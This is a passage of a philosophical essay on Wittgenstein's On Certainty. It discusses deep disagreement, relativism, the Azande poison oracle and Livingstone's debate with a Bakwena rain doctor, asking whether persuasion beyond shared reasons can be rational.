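# Whether persuasion can still be rational when shared reasons run out

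## What Wittgenstein meant by certainties, and where the problem comes from

*On Certainty* is a collection of notes on knowledge, doubt and belief that the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) wrote in the last year and a half of his life. Most of them concern things people take for granted so firmly that they would hardly call them beliefs, such as that they have two hands, that the earth is very old, or that their name is what they think it is. Late in the book, Wittgenstein imagines meeting people who take quite different things for granted. He writes that he could give them reasons, but that reasons go only so far and after them comes persuasion, and he gives the example of missionaries converting natives. He did not say whether this kind of persuasion can be rational. If it cannot, some disagreements can be won only by non-rational means.

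### The notebooks and their editions

The notes grew out of Wittgenstein's visit to his former pupil Norman Malcolm, who taught at Cornell University in New York State. Wittgenstein sailed to the United States in July 1949, and the two discussed a pair of papers by the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore had claimed to know for certain some very ordinary propositions, including that here is one hand and that the earth existed long before his birth, and he had used the first in a proof that a world outside the mind exists. Wittgenstein thought highly of one of the papers but believed that Moore had misused the words "I know". He fell ill during the visit and learned in November that he had prostate cancer. The hormone treatment clouded his thinking so badly that he wrote nothing between late September 1950 and early March 1951. After stopping it, he wrote more than half of the book's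 676 numbered sections in the seven weeks before 27 April 1951, and died two days later. He wrote the remark about missionaries in those weeks, but he had already written about persuasion before the break, in section 262.

In the preface to Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* (1969), G. E. M. Anscombe and G. H. von Wright, two of his literary executors, warned that all of it was first-draft material he had not lived to polish. Jakola reports in *G. H. von Wright's Unpublished Edition of Wittgenstein's "Last Writings"* that Wittgenstein never typed or dictated these last notebooks and, apart from some remarks on colour, did not substantially revise them. The preface also said that the book was not a selection, but the Oxford philosopher P. M. S. Hacker, who re-edited and retranslated the text as Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* (2025), says it plainly was. Anscombe believed that the notebooks contained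 a single treatise on certainty, and she left out remarks on how sure we can be of what other people think and feel, even where they followed directly from remarks she printed. Hacker has put nineteen of them back at section 523 and collected others in appendices. The few sections on persuasion are therefore jottings from notebooks in which Wittgenstein had not marked out a book, and they are not enough on their own to support a theory of rationality.

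One of Hacker's changes to the translation bears directly on persuasion. The German word *Gründe* can mean either "grounds" or "reasons". The 1969 translation of section 4 has "Grounds for doubt are lacking!", while Hacker's version has "For doubting, I lack reasons." He prefers "reasons" because it keeps the link with reasoning and rationality. The older translation already had "reasons" in the remark about missionaries, but it had "grounds" in several of the passages that explain that remark. Using the same word in both places makes it easier to see that the reasons that run out at the end of the book are the same ones whose limits Wittgenstein examines from the first pages.

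### Certainties, world-pictures and bedrock

If someone says "I don't know whether there is a hand there", one can answer "Look closer". Wittgenstein considers this possibility of making sure an essential feature of the language-game, his term for a way of using words together with the activities it belongs to. But when Moore holds up his hand in front of himself in good light, nothing would count as looking closer. Wittgenstein remarks that, in normal circumstances, having two hands is as certain as anything he could produce as evidence for it. A man who doubted it and looked down to check would be relying on his eyes, and he has no more right to trust his eyes than to trust that he has hands. Similarly, Wittgenstein asks how he could rely on what "true" and "false" mean if he could be wrong about being called L. W.

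Philosophers now use "certainties" or "hinge commitments" for whatever a person takes for granted so firmly that testing and doubting other things depend on it. The second term comes from sections 341 to 343 of *On Certainty*, where Wittgenstein writes that our questions and doubts depend on some propositions being exempt from doubt, like hinges on which the rest turn. Historians check the story of Napoleon, but they do not check whether every report about him is a forgery or a delusion, and if they tried, they would have nothing left to check with. Wittgenstein denies that we leave such things untested only for lack of time: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." A proposition is exempt because of its role in inquiry, and it can lose that role, which is why he also compares certainties to a riverbed that can shift.

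Certainties together make up what Wittgenstein calls a world-picture, the inherited background against which a person tells true from false. In section 94 he writes that he did not get his picture of the world by satisfying himself that it was correct. In section 95 he says that the propositions describing it might belong to a kind of mythology, and that they work like the rules of a game, which a person can learn by playing without being told the rules. Children, for example, learn to fetch books and sit in armchairs rather than learning that books and armchairs exist.

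An earlier work, the *Philosophical Investigations*, describes what happens when someone asks for a justification of all this. A teacher who has shown a pupil how to go on adding two may be asked why that is the right way to go on. She can repeat the examples and explain the rule again, but at some point she has no further justification to give. In section 217 Wittgenstein calls this point bedrock, where his spade is turned and he is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do." Different people may reach bedrock in different places, and the trouble over persuasion arises when they do.

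People at bedrock are not necessarily being unreasonable. A belief is rational, roughly, when the believer's reasons support it, and irrational when she holds it against her reasons, as a gambler does who thinks a fair coin is due to land heads. Certainties fit neither description. Wittgenstein does say of his having a brain that everything speaks for it and nothing against it, so evidence is not exactly missing, but any evidence he cited would be no surer than the certainty it was meant to support. He wanted to conceive of such certainty as lying "beyond being justified or unjustified". The usual word for such a commitment is "arational", meaning that reasons neither support it nor count against it.

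Philosophers disagree about how far the arational reaches. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard, in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*, agree that Wittgenstein did not regard certainties as things we know, but they differ on whether certainties are propositions at all. Moyal-Sharrock thinks they work like rules of grammar, which can be put into words but are not true or false. She points to section 205 of *On Certainty*, where the ground of what we call true is "not true nor yet false". On her reading, two people with different certainties do not contradict each other the way two witnesses do, so it is hard to see what evidence could bear on their difference.

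At this point, many readers begin to worry about relativism. Epistemic relativism is the view that a belief is justified only relative to some system of standards, and that there is no neutral ranking of such systems, so nobody can show that one is better than another without relying on the standards of one of them. Nothing said so far commits Wittgenstein to this view, because all inquiry could need fixed points without every set of fixed points being equally good. It is a further question what someone can do, short of force, about fixed points that differ from their own.

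### Fogelin's argument

Most later writers start from an argument in Robert Fogelin's *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005), a reprint of a 1985 article. Fogelin, who taught philosophy at Dartmouth College, addressed the article to the informal logic movement, whose members teach students to assess everyday arguments with little formal logic. He feared that they were promising too much.

Fogelin calls an exchange normal when the parties share a broad background of beliefs and preferences, and also share procedures for settling their disagreements. His first example is an argument about errands. One person wants to take a certain road so that they pick up the fish last; the other objects that they should pick up the ice cream last, because it will melt. They can settle this because both know the local roads and both want the ice cream frozen and the fish fresh, though neither mentions these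 things. Similarly, two baseball fans who disagree about which player hit more triples last year look it up. If a third person asks why they trust record books at all, the fans will dismiss the question, because the reliability of record books is part of the framework in which they argue.

Fogelin argues that all our ways of assessing arguments appeal to common ground. When we call a man pig-headed, for example, we mean that he clings to his position against reasons that ought to compel him, and whose force he would recognise if less were at stake. When we call him biased, we mean that he has suppressed relevant facts. To the extent that people lack a shared background, then, argument between them is impossible. Fogelin stresses that this is a stronger claim than saying that such arguments never get settled. He means that the conditions for arguing are absent, and that people who go on using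 the language of proof are appealing to a shared background that does not exist.

A deep disagreement is a disagreement over the certainties or standards by which people normally settle disagreements. Fogelin calls it a clash of "framework propositions". Heat or stubbornness does not make a disagreement deep, and the parties may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous. They may also agree on every relevant fact. Opponents over abortion, for example, can agree on when a foetus first has a heartbeat or could survive outside the womb and still disagree about its moral status. Fogelin finds that bringing the hidden framework propositions to the surface and arguing about them does not help. Someone who holds that a soul enters the fertilised egg will, when asked why, point to a tradition, to revelation and to faith. The proposition belongs to a whole system of mutually supporting propositions, together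 with models and ways of acting, and the critic would have to argue with all of it at once.

Fogelin's second example is affirmative action quotas. Opponents object that quotas are unfair however well they are administered, because some beneficiaries never suffered from prejudice, some victims of prejudice get nothing, and people who gained nothing from past discrimination bear part of the burden. Defenders can grant all of this and answer that a ruling white majority, as a group, inflicted prejudice on black Americans as a group, and that the claim to redress is one group's claim against another. Opponents assume that only individuals have moral claims, while defenders assume that groups have them too. He writes of adjudicating between these assumptions, "I confess that I do not see how."

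He says no rational procedures could resolve deep disagreements, writing "NONE" in capitals, and he quotes Wittgenstein's sections on oracles and persuasion in support. He does not think such disagreements are common, because people belong to many overlapping ways of life. A man who considers nature conservation impious because the second coming is near may still be an expert on short-term lease options.

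### Replies to Fogelin

Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, found Fogelin's examples odd. He argued that the parties to the abortion and quota debates have plainly been arguing, some of them at a very high level, so the conditions for argument must be present, even if the parties don't agree enough to finish. Lugg proposed treating shared belief as something people move towards rather than fall back on. Each side can bring out unnoticed strengths in its own view and unnoticed weaknesses in the other, and the two may reach a common position that neither held at the start. He thought the quota debate already showed some movement of this kind. He also remarked, in a note, that Fogelin's cases are far more prosaic than Wittgenstein's, since Wittgenstein was writing about claims that it makes no sense to deny.

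Lugg's account leaves open how to show a weakness to someone who lacks the standards by which it is a weakness. Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, raised this problem with two imaginary debaters, Jack and Jill. Suppose Jill confuses equality of legal rights with equality of ability. If Jack can expose the confusion by appealing to other things she accepts, he persuades her rationally, but the disagreement was shallow. If nothing she accepts will do it, he can only put her in a position to see the distinction for herself, as one might open a blind so that someone sees it is raining. Davson-Galle counts this as non-rational groundwork for later argument.

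A different response is to change what counts as resolving a disagreement. In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, Feldman holds that a rational resolution is available whenever some presentation of arguments and evidence ought to bring the parties into agreement, whether or not it would. He imagines two people who disagree about who won baseball's 1955 World Series and find that two equally good reference books conflict. Both should suspend judgement. This resolves their disagreement, because neither still believes what the other denies, though the question of who won stays open. He sees no reason to treat "groups have moral standing" differently. A person's total evidence supports the claim, counts against it, or is neutral, and in each case there is an attitude that both parties ought to take.

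Feldman's solution works best when the disputed proposition is least like a hinge. It works quite well for quotas, because people do change their minds about group rights after hearing arguments, and a thoughtful person can stay undecided. It works much less well for the propositions Wittgenstein was writing about, such as that one has hands or that the earth existed last century. Suspending judgement about these would not be a cautious middle position. In section 231 Wittgenstein says that if someone doubted that the earth existed a hundred years ago, he would not know what that person would still accept as evidence.

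Godden and Brenner (2010), in *Wittgenstein and the Logic of Deep Disagreement*, think that both replies mistake the kind of difference at issue. They borrow a comparison from Hacker. If two people disagree about a measurement, one of them has misread the ruler, but if they differ over the measure, they have not yet agreed on a ruler to misread. Feldman assumes that the measure already exists when he speaks of the proper evaluation of the evidence. When he widens "evidence" to include the practices behind a framework proposition, he treats those practices as support for applying a concept, when in fact they give the concept its content. Lugg is mistaken about what people need to share. A discussion can end in shared opinions, but these depend on a shared training in how to judge, which a discussion cannot supply simply by going on longer.

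The criticism is sound for differences in certainty, but it shows less about Fogelin's own examples, where the two sides have had much the same training and use most of the same measures. Godden and Brenner insist that people must share a good deal of common life to disagree at all, which is why one cannot disagree with a lion. They also reject Fogelin's conclusion. They understand persuasion as introducing a person to a new concept, which can involve reasoning by analogy. Someone who declines to count a mobile as a kind of sculpture may be rigid or unimaginative, but he has not made a mistake, and one can still give him something to think about.

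Their position depends on a distinction that Fogelin overlooks. Turner and Wright (2005) separate his modest claim, that argument cannot resolve some disputes, from the more radical claim that those disputes cannot be resolved rationally. The second follows from the first only if argument is the only rational way to change a mind. Davson-Galle's example of opening a blind suggests that it is not, since someone who looks out and sees rain has heard no argument, yet there is nothing wrong with how he came to his belief. Let a reason be a consideration that counts in favour of a claim by standards the hearer already accepts, and let persuasion be bringing someone to a view when no such reason is enough. Opening a blind might then be persuasion, but so might a threat, or years of schooling by people who permit no questions. Fogelin asks why we should not use persuasion from the start if we must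 eventually fall back on it. He answers that people who argue claim to stand on common ground, and others can hold them responsible for that claim. People who persuade where shared reasons run out have no such common ground to answer for. Which kinds of persuasion can still be rational there, and by what standard, if the standards the hearer now accepts do not settle the matter?

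## People who consult an oracle instead of a physicist

The remark about persuasion comes at the end of a train of thought about trusting physics. In *When Paul Met Ludwig*, Martin Kusch traces it from ten sections earlier, where Wittgenstein notes that he knows only part of physics and has taken nearly all of it on other people's word. Courts rely on physicists, and someone without their training cannot overrule them. In section 605, Wittgenstein asks what would follow if a physicist's statement were superstition, as absurd a basis for a verdict as an ordeal by fire. He then dismisses the worry, because people's past trust in a bad method gives him no ground for suspecting this one. Kusch takes him to be reminding us that our trust in physics is largely blind and that physics is no worse for it. Wittgenstein then imagines people who do not share this trust.

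### Sections 608 to 612

In section 608 Wittgenstein asks whether it is wrong for him to guide his actions by the propositions of physics, and whether he should say he has no good ground for doing so. He replies by asking whether this isn't precisely what we call a "good ground". He offers no evidence for physics here. Among us, working out the loads before building a bridge is a standard example of acting on good grounds, and someone who wanted better grounds would have to explain what he had in mind.

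Section 609 imagines people who do not regard physics as a telling reason for acting. They consult an oracle instead of a physicist, and we consider them primitive for it. Wittgenstein asks whether they are wrong to do this. If we say they are, he asks, "aren't we using our language-game as a base from which to combat theirs?" His German verb is *bekämpfen*, to fight against, which describes what calling them wrong amounts to here. A historian who tells a colleague that he has the wrong date is not combating him, since both accept the same archives. We and the oracle-users share no such authority, at least on the question of whom to consult, so we are attacking their practice on grounds they do not accept.

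Wittgenstein next asks whether we are right or wrong to combat it. He doesn't answer, adding only that people will use all sorts of slogans to support what we do. Kusch concludes that we have nothing better than slogans. The philosopher Hilary Putnam thinks the word expresses distaste. In *Wittgenstein on Reference and Relativism*, one of his Gifford Lectures, he suggests that Wittgenstein wanted people to think harder about when to combat a practice, and to do it without shouting when they must. Godden and Brenner give "The White Man's Burden" as an example of such a slogan. They also retell an exchange recalled by Wittgenstein's friend Rush Rhees. Benjamin Farrington had said that, even with all the ugly sides of our civilisation, he would rather live now than as the caveman did. "Yes of course you would", Wittgenstein replied. "But would the caveman?" Putnam's reading fits the text better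 than Kusch's, because two sections later Wittgenstein says that he would certainly give reasons, which he could not say if slogans were all he had.

In section 611, Wittgenstein writes that where two irreconcilable principles really do meet, "each man declares the other a fool and heretic". A fool reasons badly, whereas a heretic may reason very well from the wrong doctrine, but calling a man either one gives him nothing to think about. The section is the easiest of the five to misread because its claim is conditional. Wittgenstein does not say that physics and the oracle are two such principles. Whether they are depends on what the oracle-users believe and do, which he does not specify.

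In section 612 of *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein questions his earlier claim that he would "combat" the other man. He now puts the word in quotation marks, as if he were no longer comfortable with it. He asks whether he wouldn't give the man reasons, and answers, "Certainly; but how far do they go?" He then says that persuasion comes at the end of reasons, and gives the example, in brackets, of missionaries converting native people.

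It matters who is speaking in these sections. Kusch reads them as a dialogue in which one voice calls the oracle-users primitive and is ready to combat them, while another keeps asking what right it has to do so. Putnam grants that the "we" of section 609 might not include Wittgenstein, who could be describing his contemporaries from a distance, but thinks the "I" of section 612 removes the doubt. This is a good argument against reading Wittgenstein as a mere observer. He had written only "we" up to that point, so when he writes "I said" he includes himself in the earlier "we". It does not follow that he thought his side could prove its case.

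### The relativist argument

Paul Boghossian of New York University, who opposes relativism, nevertheless finds it in these remarks. In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) he sets out the argument that he thinks Wittgenstein was gesturing towards, and Kusch restates its steps roughly as follows:

1. We encounter people whose standards for justifying beliefs differ from ours in at least one fundamental principle.
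2. When we do, we owe a justification of our own standards.
3. We have nothing but our own standards to justify them with.
4. Nobody may justify a form of reasoning by using that same form of reasoning.

If all four hold, we cannot justify our standards against theirs. Boghossian assumes, and thinks the relativist will agree, that if some standards were absolutely correct, people could in principle have justified beliefs about which ones. Since people cannot have such beliefs, the relativist concludes that no standards are absolutely correct, and that a belief is justified only relative to a system of standards.

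Other relativist readers start from earlier sections. Grayling, in *Wittgenstein on Scepticism and Certainty*, describes the notes as recording "a journey not an arrival". He still finds strong relativism in the remarks on how language-games and ideas of the reasonable change over time, because a change of framework can reverse what once made sense as knowledge or as doubt. Rudolf Haller, an Austrian philosopher, asks what we could say to people with a different inherited background, and concludes that we would have no ground for deciding between judgements that rest on different world-pictures. Both readings support the first and third steps. But a relativist also needs to show that a change of framework is never an improvement, and neither reading does.

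Wittgenstein supplies the first step, as an imagined case, and comes close to the third when he speaks of using our language-game as a base, but he does not supply the others. Kusch thinks he would reject them, because he nowhere suggests that meeting strangers obliges us to justify our standards, and because he expects us simply to use the standards we have when we combat or persuade. Boghossian, appealing to Wittgenstein, also rejects the fourth step. He proposes that each thinker is entitled to use the standards he finds himself with, without first showing that they are correct, and that a rival system calls them into question only when its achievements are impressive enough to raise a legitimate doubt. On this view, the oracle-users would call our standards into question only if their system had such achievements.

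Kusch objects to Boghossian's talk of entitlement because Wittgenstein speaks instead of trust and of "something animal". The difference matters for persuasion because the physicist's entitlement to his own standards gives him no argument for changing the oracle-users' minds if all thinkers, including them, are entitled to the standards they inherit.

### No neutral ranking, and equal correctness

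In *Wittgenstein's On Certainty and Relativism*, Kusch argues that parts of *On Certainty* support a much weaker relativism. He first collected definitions from relativists and their critics so that his criteria would not come from Wittgenstein. On his account, relativists must hold that a belief is justified only relative to a system of standards, that more than one such system is possible, and that the systems conflict. They must also deny that people can move from one system to another by rational comparison, and refuse, in some sense, to rank the systems. Many relativists add that our standards are an accident of history, or that we ought to tolerate other people's, but Kusch considers these claims optional.

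Ilham Dilman, a philosopher in the Wittgensteinian tradition, had argued that such a conflict could never arise. If meaning depends on the language-game, people with different language-games share no proposition that one side could assert and the other deny. Kusch answers that systems can also exclude each other in practice. Suppose one court convicts on the word of an oracle and another on the testimony of witnesses. The courts may mean different things by "proof", but if they reach opposite verdicts on the same prisoner, only one verdict can be carried out.

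The two courts also help to separate two claims that people often confuse. The first is that no neutral ranking of the courts exists, meaning that any test of which one convicts the right people will itself rely on some way of finding out who did it. The oracle's supporters can reject a test that relies on witnesses, and their opponents can reject one that relies on the oracle. The second claim is that the two courts are equally correct. Kusch points out that this is hard to reconcile with the first claim, because a person would need a neutral position to see that the systems were equal. A careful relativist will therefore deny only that there is a neutral ranking, and may still condemn the oracle if he admits that he does so by his own standards.

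Kusch's own proposal uses an idea from the English philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams called a confrontation between two outlooks "real" when adopting the other outlook is a live option for a group, and "notional" when it is not. In a notional confrontation, people could not reach the other outlook by reasoned comparison, although they might be converted to it and still keep their hold on reality. Williams thought that in such cases a reflective person finds that words of appraisal, such as "justified" or "mistaken", do not properly apply. He can say them, but they sound forced. Kusch calls this attitude a "relativism of distance", a term he takes from Williams.

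Kusch goes through about thirty places where Wittgenstein imagines somebody denying a certainty. Wittgenstein's reactions vary with how distant the speaker is. He would think a friend deranged, teach a child, and say of some foreigners that they simply know less than we do. With others, chiefly in matters of religion and magic, he would tolerate the difference. Kusch concludes that Wittgenstein had no general theory of relativism but allowed relativism as one fitting response among several. In *Disagreement, Certainties, Relativism* (2018), Kusch himself holds that the right response to a clash of certainties depends on what kind of certainty is at stake.

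This makes the oracle an awkward case for him, since its users consult it *instead of the physicist*, and he says that Wittgenstein was not tempted by relativism about natural science. He reads sections 608 to 612 in two somewhat different ways. In *Wittgenstein's On Certainty and Relativism* he sides with Boghossian and finds strong relativistic sentiments there. In *When Paul Met Ludwig* he describes them as a sketch of our natural anti-relativism about science, and says that few of us feel any ambivalence about physics when we hear of people who trust oracles. He adds that a relativist could still use these remarks. If only blind trust prevents us from being relativists about physics, then relativism is impossible to live by, but nobody has refuted it. The second reading follows the order of the remarks more closely, because Wittgenstein starts from our trust in physics and never withdraws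 it.

### Putnam's case against relativism

Putnam was dismayed when he first read these sections, but later decided that the relativist interpretation could not be right. His main argument concerns the words "true" and "reasonable". A relativist will say that when we combat the oracle, our scientific statements are true only in our language-game. Putnam answers that a man who says he is eating dinner is talking about his meal. If he says instead that this is true in his language-game, he is commenting on the language-game as though from outside, and Putnam reads *On Certainty* as denying that we can step outside it. So if Wittgenstein found trial by ordeal absurd, he believed it was absurd, without the hidden qualification "in our language-game".

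Anscombe once asked Wittgenstein whether he would try to talk a friend out of a belief in faith healing. He said that he would, but that he didn't know why. Saul Kripke offered Putnam this story as clear evidence that Wittgenstein was a relativist. Putnam thought Wittgenstein was recoiling from slogans, and saw that it was useless to say penicillin treats pneumonia better than prayer does to someone who did not accept the premise. He did not believe Wittgenstein doubted the claim himself.

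According to Kusch, some interpreters go further and read the remark on persuasion as a reminder that the oracle-users have a lot of physics to learn. On this view, which Kusch ascribes to Putnam and the epistemologist Michael Williams, the oracle-users ought to accept our scientific reasons whether or not they recognise them as reasons. Kusch replies by asking why Wittgenstein didn't say so if that is what he meant. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to find the view in section 612, where Wittgenstein says only that he would give reasons and that they would run out. It is a much weaker objection to Putnam's argument about the word "true", which does not depend on whether the oracle-users ought to learn physics. Wittgenstein's silence does not support the relativist either, since, as Kusch grants, he also does not say that the oracle is as good as physics.

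Putnam's argument refutes the claim that both practices are equally correct, because someone who uses "true" without qualification is not treating them as equals. It does not refute the claim that no neutral ranking of them exists, which Putnam comes close to accepting when he says that our language-game rests on trust and has no guarantee from Reason with a capital R. He and Kusch disagree less about the passage than the labels suggest.

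### The poison oracle of the Azande

Wittgenstein does not explain how his oracle works, so philosophers have usually borrowed the oracles of the Azande, a people of central Africa, which the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described in a 1937 book. Mounce (1973), in *Understanding a Primitive Society*, goes through one consultation. A man wants to know whether someone called Ndoruma has put bad medicine on the roof of his hut. The Azande give a fowl a substance called *benge* and ask a yes-or-no question, having decided beforehand which answer the fowl's death will mean. Suppose that death means yes and the fowl dies. They then give *benge* to another fowl and ask whether the oracle spoke truly about Ndoruma, and this time survival means yes. A batch of poison strong enough to kill every bird would therefore give contradictory answers.

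When a pronouncement turns out false, the Azande say, for instance, that the *benge* was bad, that the operator was unclean, or that sorcery interfered, and they go on consulting the oracle. Evans-Pritchard did not think this showed any defect of logic. The French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl had held that so-called primitive peoples have minds unsuited to logical thought. Evans-Pritchard replied that the Azande reason as well as Europeans do, but from different principles of explanation, which their society has taught them. He added that European principles accord with objective reality and Azande principles do not, since there are no witches.

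The British philosopher Peter Winch objected to that addition in a 1964 article. Evans-Pritchard needs a notion of reality independent of both science and magic to say that only science agrees with reality, and Winch argued that no such notion makes sense. People learn to distinguish the real from the unreal within a language, and a language may contain several ways of doing it. Evans-Pritchard had used the scientific way to judge magic, which would be fair only if magic were a kind of science. Winch thought it was not. He pointed out that the Azande keep consulting their oracle whatever happens afterwards, and he took this as a sign that its pronouncements were not predictions.

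Mounce accepts the argument about reality but denies that it settles anything about the Azande, because it shows only that a magical practice may have its own notion of what is real. To find out whether the Azande practice does, we must look at how they use the oracle. If its pronouncements were not predictions, a false one would not matter to the Azande, and they would not need to explain it away. Winch's view also makes the second fowl hard to understand. Mounce compares it to checking a witness. A man who has heard that Ndoruma was seen on the roof may still wonder whether the witness is reliable, because he wants to know what Ndoruma did, not just what the witness said. Mounce contrasts this with a scene in Tolstoy, where Caucasian tribesmen, cornered by Russian cavalry, sing a death lament and bind themselves together with leather thongs. They know they are about to die, and the ceremony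 is their way of meeting death, which cannot be checked for accuracy as a prediction can.

Mounce has the stronger argument in this exchange about the oracle. Winch is more convincing on the Azande harvest rites, which he discussed with the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. *Giving Hostages to Irrationality?* (Hertzberg 2017) explains their disagreement. Both thought that we understand an action only when we can see what counts in its favour. MacIntyre held that the standards for this could not be local, because then nobody could understand a foreign culture and no culture could criticise itself. He also thought that an explanation of why a society counts certain standards as rational must sometimes begin from the fact that they *are* rational. Winch replied that standards are open-ended. We can extend our own to take in something that first made no sense to us, and the people we study can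 revise theirs. He suggested, for example, that the harvest rites gave the Azande an occasion to contemplate how completely they depended on the crops, and that we might compare the rites to a wedding or a funeral rather than see them as a poor agricultural technique.

Hertzberg, who is sympathetic to Winch, notices that MacIntyre shifts between rationality by our norms and rationality as such. He also doubts that a society has anything as definite as "standards of intelligibility". To someone who knows football, rugby players seem to break the rules without penalty, but knowing football still helps her see that they are playing a game. The same knowledge may mislead her about a bullfight. Hertzberg thinks that understanding in such cases is often a person's own response to what others see in an activity, and need not consist in finding that the activity meets a standard.

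### Criticism from outside

Winch did more than ask for patience, at least as his critics read him. Cahill, in *Towards a Philosophical Anthropology of Culture*, attributes to him the view that practices are immune to criticism from outside. On this account, a critic who attacks the Azande notion of reality in European terms is confusing two grammars and talking nonsense, rather than saying something false. If this were so, we would not be entitled to use the word "wrong" in section 609, and could offer only persuasion from the start.

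The American philosopher Cora Diamond published several papers against this position. Cahill, who had always had some regard for Winch, thinks that she succeeded, and he reconstructs the core of her objection with an example from Wittgenstein's early *Tractatus*. "Socrates is identical" means nothing because nobody has yet given "identical" a meaning in that place, not because the word has a meaning that doesn't fit there. Somebody could still give it one. To show that a certain criticism of the Azande *cannot* make sense, Winch would have to understand what the critic was trying to say. If he can understand it, the criticism is not nonsense, and if he can't, he doesn't know what he is ruling out. The objection removes a general reason for refusing to consider criticisms of the oracle, but it doesn't prove that any particular criticism is sound.

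A distinction in Anscombe also weakens the case for immunity. In *La question de l'idéalisme linguistique*, the French translation of a 1976 essay, Anscombe (2019) accepts Wittgenstein's remark that grammar expresses essence but denies that grammar creates it. What we call "pain" depends on how we use the word, and another tribe might use a similar word only where there was a visible wound. It does not follow that there would have been no pain if nobody had ever spoken. If someone asks which pain she means, ours or the tribe's, Anscombe answers that we are speaking our own language and mean what we mean by it. The same distinction applies to the man with the hut. An outsider has to learn the Azande idea of bad medicine from the Azande, but whether Ndoruma climbed onto the roof that night does not depend on anyone's idea.

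Winch's defenders answer that he never meant to shield anybody from criticism. Hertzberg's account of Winch's reply to MacIntyre partly supports them, since Winch insisted there that standards respond to criticism and that studying another way of life means extending our own. Some go further and say that Winch put forward no doctrine about reality, and only rearranged facts that Evans-Pritchard had already reported so that they would look less puzzling. That may be the most attractive way to read him, but it gives up the strong claim, and an outsider who has learned what the Azande are doing is then free to tell them that they are wrong.

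### How far the reasons go

Godden and Brenner are not sure that the oracle-users are mistaken, or even that they could be, as the discussion so far has assumed. The oracle-users learn from experience in ordinary matters, so we should in principle be able to prove to them that consulting a physicist has practical advantages. But if they saw those advantages and gave them little weight, we could justify our way of doing things to them only by pointing to aims that they accept. Godden and Brenner also ask whether consulting an oracle rests on a mistaken theory at all. When the Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis disproved the old theories of contagion, it was reasonable to abandon the practices that depended on them. But Wittgenstein, commenting on the anthropologist James Frazer, wrote that we can speak of an error only when pointing it out is enough to make people give up the practice. He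 thought that this was not so with religious customs, and Godden and Brenner suggest that consulting the oracle may be more like a religious custom than a rule of hygiene. They add that we may still have to object to a practice on moral grounds if it is cruel or unjust, though people who do so are sometimes only being chauvinistic.

The suggestion could be true of Wittgenstein's invented people, but the little he tells us about them counts against it. They consult the oracle in place of the physicist, so presumably they ask it some of the same questions. The suggestion is hard to accept for the Azande, who ask questions with true or false answers and take precautions against getting the false one. The criterion that Godden and Brenner borrow from Wittgenstein is also too generous, since people often cling to plain errors after someone has pointed them out. Mounce better explains why "mistake"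 sounds too weak here. He asks readers to imagine sticking a pin through the eye in a drawing of their mother, and then hearing that she is going blind. Many would feel for a moment that they had caused it, and would tell themselves that the thought was absurd. They would not call it mistaken, because that would imply that it might have been correct.

The way the Azande consult their oracle gives a partial answer to Wittgenstein's question about how far reasons go. They accept that a pronouncement can be false and should be checked, and they reject a result that contradicts itself. A visitor could therefore give them reasons that count by standards they already hold. He could propose asking the oracle questions whose answers everybody will know by the next day, and counting how often it is right. He could also point out that bad *benge*, an unclean operator and sorcery could together explain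 away any result. Boghossian concludes from such common ground that trust in the oracle is not a fundamental principle. If it were, the Azande would be letting the oracle overrule observation in some matters and not in others, without a principle for choosing. Kusch replies that there is a principle, because they consult it mainly about adultery and the causes of illness, accidents and death, where hard evidence is difficult to get.

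That reply shows where the reasons would run out. The visitor's count would cover only questions that someone can check, whereas the Azande mostly ask about matters that nobody can. He would want to argue that a method which fails where we can test it deserves no trust where we cannot. An Azande elder might accept that principle, in which case the visitor has argued him out of the oracle and needs no persuasion. Or the elder might say that the oracle was never meant for testable questions and naturally misbehaves when people play with it. The visitor could then only try to get the elder to find it as odd as he does that a method should work only where nobody can check it. Wittgenstein's remark about persuasion fits this second conversation, but neither his phrase "fool and heretic" nor his bracketed mention of missionaries settles whether the elder, if he came round, would have done so rationally.

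## Missionaries and the people they set out to convert

In section 612, Wittgenstein tells his reader to think of what happens when missionaries convert native people, but he doesn't describe the persuasion, as if everybody knew how it went. Missionaries wrote a great deal about it, and some recorded arguments that they lost. One of them was David Livingstone, a Scottish doctor whom the London Missionary Society sent to southern Africa. He spent much of the 1840s among the Bakwena, a Tswana people in what is now Botswana, and argued with them about whether medicines could bring rain, a question close to the one Wittgenstein imagines putting to an oracle.

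### The missionary and the rain doctor

The argument took place during a drought. According to Livingstone's *Missionary Travels* (1857), the rains failed in his first year with the Bakwena. At his suggestion the whole community moved forty miles to the Kolobeng river and dug a canal to water their gardens. The canal worked for one season, but then less than ten inches of rain fell in two years and the river dried up. The Bakwena could sometimes see rain falling on hills ten miles away, and they noticed that neighbours who never prayed were getting plenty of it.

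The book presents the argument as a dialogue between a "medical doctor" and a "rain doctor". In *The Missionary and the Rainmaker*, Stanley (2014) compares it with two earlier versions in Livingstone's notebooks and concludes that it is a composite of several conversations. We have only Livingstone's record of the argument, though he gave his opponent many of the best lines.

The medical doctor says that God alone commands the clouds. The rain doctor agrees that God makes the rain, and says the medicines are his way of praying for it. As evidence, he says he made rain for years at an earlier Bakwena town, and that the women who grew fat there will confirm it. The medical doctor then appeals to the Bible, where Christ tells people to pray in his name, not by means of medicines. The rain doctor answers that God told his own people something different. God gave white people guns, horses and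 wagons, he says, and gave black people the spear, cattle and the knowledge of rainmaking. He adds that the Bakwena don't understand the white man's book but don't despise it.

Shared reasons run out here for the first time, since each man relies on a report of God's words that the other has no reason to accept. The medical doctor then raises an objection that doesn't depend on the Bible. He accuses the rain doctor of waiting until clouds gather, using his medicines and then taking credit for the rain. The rain doctor replies that medical doctors do the same, taking credit when patients recover, although patients recover or die as God pleases. He argues that if a patient's death doesn't shake the medical doctor's trust in his medicine, a failure to bring rain shouldn't shake the rain doctor's trust in his own.

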